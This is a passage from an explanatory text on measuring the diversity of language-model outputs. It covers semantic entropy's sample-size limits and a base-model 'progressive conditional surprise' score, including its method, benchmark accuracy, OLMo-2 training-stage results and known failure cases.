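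The number of samples also limits how much semantic entropy can be measured. With 24 answers, the estimate can't exceed ln 24, or 3.18 nats, even if the model's answers have 50 equally likely meanings and the true entropy is 3.91 nats. An estimate close to the limit means the sample was too small to measure the true entropy.

Incoherent answers create the opposite problem, since a judge will probably put each one in its own group. Springer and colleagues point out that many of the base models' varied outputs are off topic or of low quality. A fall in semantic entropy may therefore be partly an improvement, so researchers should also measure quality. The grouping method can also change the result a great deal, as it did in Liu's study of factual questions.

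### Can a base model learn to predict the next sample?

Khoriaty and colleagues measure diversity without sorting the responses, using a method called progressive conditional surprise. It relies on a base model's ability to pick up patterns from its context. They give the base model the prompt and then the policy's responses one after another, labelled "Response A", "Response B" and so on. If the responses share an idea, the later ones become easier to predict.

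The steps are as follows:

1. Sample n responses from the policy.
2. Put them in random order and let the base model score them in a single pass.
3. Divide each response's total surprisal by its length in bytes. The result for the response in position k is a_k.
4. Repeat with other random orders and average the results, so that no single response determines the value at any position.

A policy that keeps repeating one idea produces a curve that falls sharply towards zero. If the responses have little in common, the curve declines slowly and levels off higher up. Random characters never become predictable, so their curve stays high, and the last value a_n would make noise look like the most diverse output of all. To prevent this, Khoriaty and colleagues multiply a_n by a coherence term C, which is 2 raised to the power of minus the average surprisal per byte when the base model scores each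 response on its own. Invented figures show how the score works:

| Responses | Surprisal alone | After reading the others (a_n) | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different and coherent | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One idea repeated | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Random characters | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.016 | 0.09 |

Surprisal here is in bits per byte.

The method needs no embeddings, judge or labelled data, but the context gets long. Ten responses of 100 tokens take about 1,000 tokens per pass, or 25,000 across the 25 response orders used in one of the experiments. With responses of 1,000 tokens, the same 25 orders would take 250,000 tokens per prompt.

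Khoriaty and colleagues tested the score on sets of texts written by people. Each writer had produced five different continuations of a prompt, then five paraphrases of one of them, and a good measure should tell the two sets apart. In its best test, the score classified 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings from SentBERT, an older model. Across nine tests, the score was 3 to 17 percentage points less accurate than SentBERT, and its lowest accuracy was 63.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. A much larger base model didn't close the gap. Khoriaty and colleagues also chose their formula after seeing the results on this benchmark, so these figures may overstate the score's accuracy.

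Embedding distance, which the 2023 reply had abandoned, thus agreed best with the human-written sets. The benchmark can't show how much better embedding distance is than token entropy, because texts written by people have no policy entropy to measure.

Khoriaty and colleagues then scored OLMo-2-7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, after each stage of training. On a set of general instructions, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. About three quarters of the drop came from SFT and almost none from RLVR, much as Karouzos and colleagues found with embeddings in Olmo 3. Lexical and embedding-based measures showed the same loss on the same responses.

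The score ranked some artificial examples wrongly. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, a set of scrambled responses built on a few templates scored 0.29, while a coherent set with three distinct ideas scored 0.19. The model learned all three ideas within ten responses, so the last ones had low surprisal. With GPT-2, an older and weaker model, the score ranked the two sets correctly. Khoriaty and colleagues advise looking at the whole curve in such cases, because it should fall more gradually for three ideas than for one, even if it ends low for both.

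The formula also mixes diversity with reference surprisal, which is a particular problem for reinforcement learning because sharpening lowers reference surprisal by itself. Suppose the responses have nothing in common, so that reading some of them never helps predict the rest. If each has a surprisal of 1.0 bits per byte, the score is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50. If training makes the policy write plainer prose at 0.5 bits per byte, the score falls to 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.35, although the responses still have nothing in common. Publishing the first and last points of the curve separately would help, because the difference between them comes only from what the responses share.

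Shared phrasing lowers the score, just as shared content does. If every response opens with the same polite phrase, the base model learns to predict it, and the score falls even if the ideas differ. But paraphrases of one idea keep some of their surprisal, because the base model still has to predict the new wording.

In the OLMo test, the program stopped each response after 100 tokens and cut the responses to every prompt to the same length. A set of long stories that began differently but all ended in a wedding would have received a high score, because the base model would not have processed the endings.
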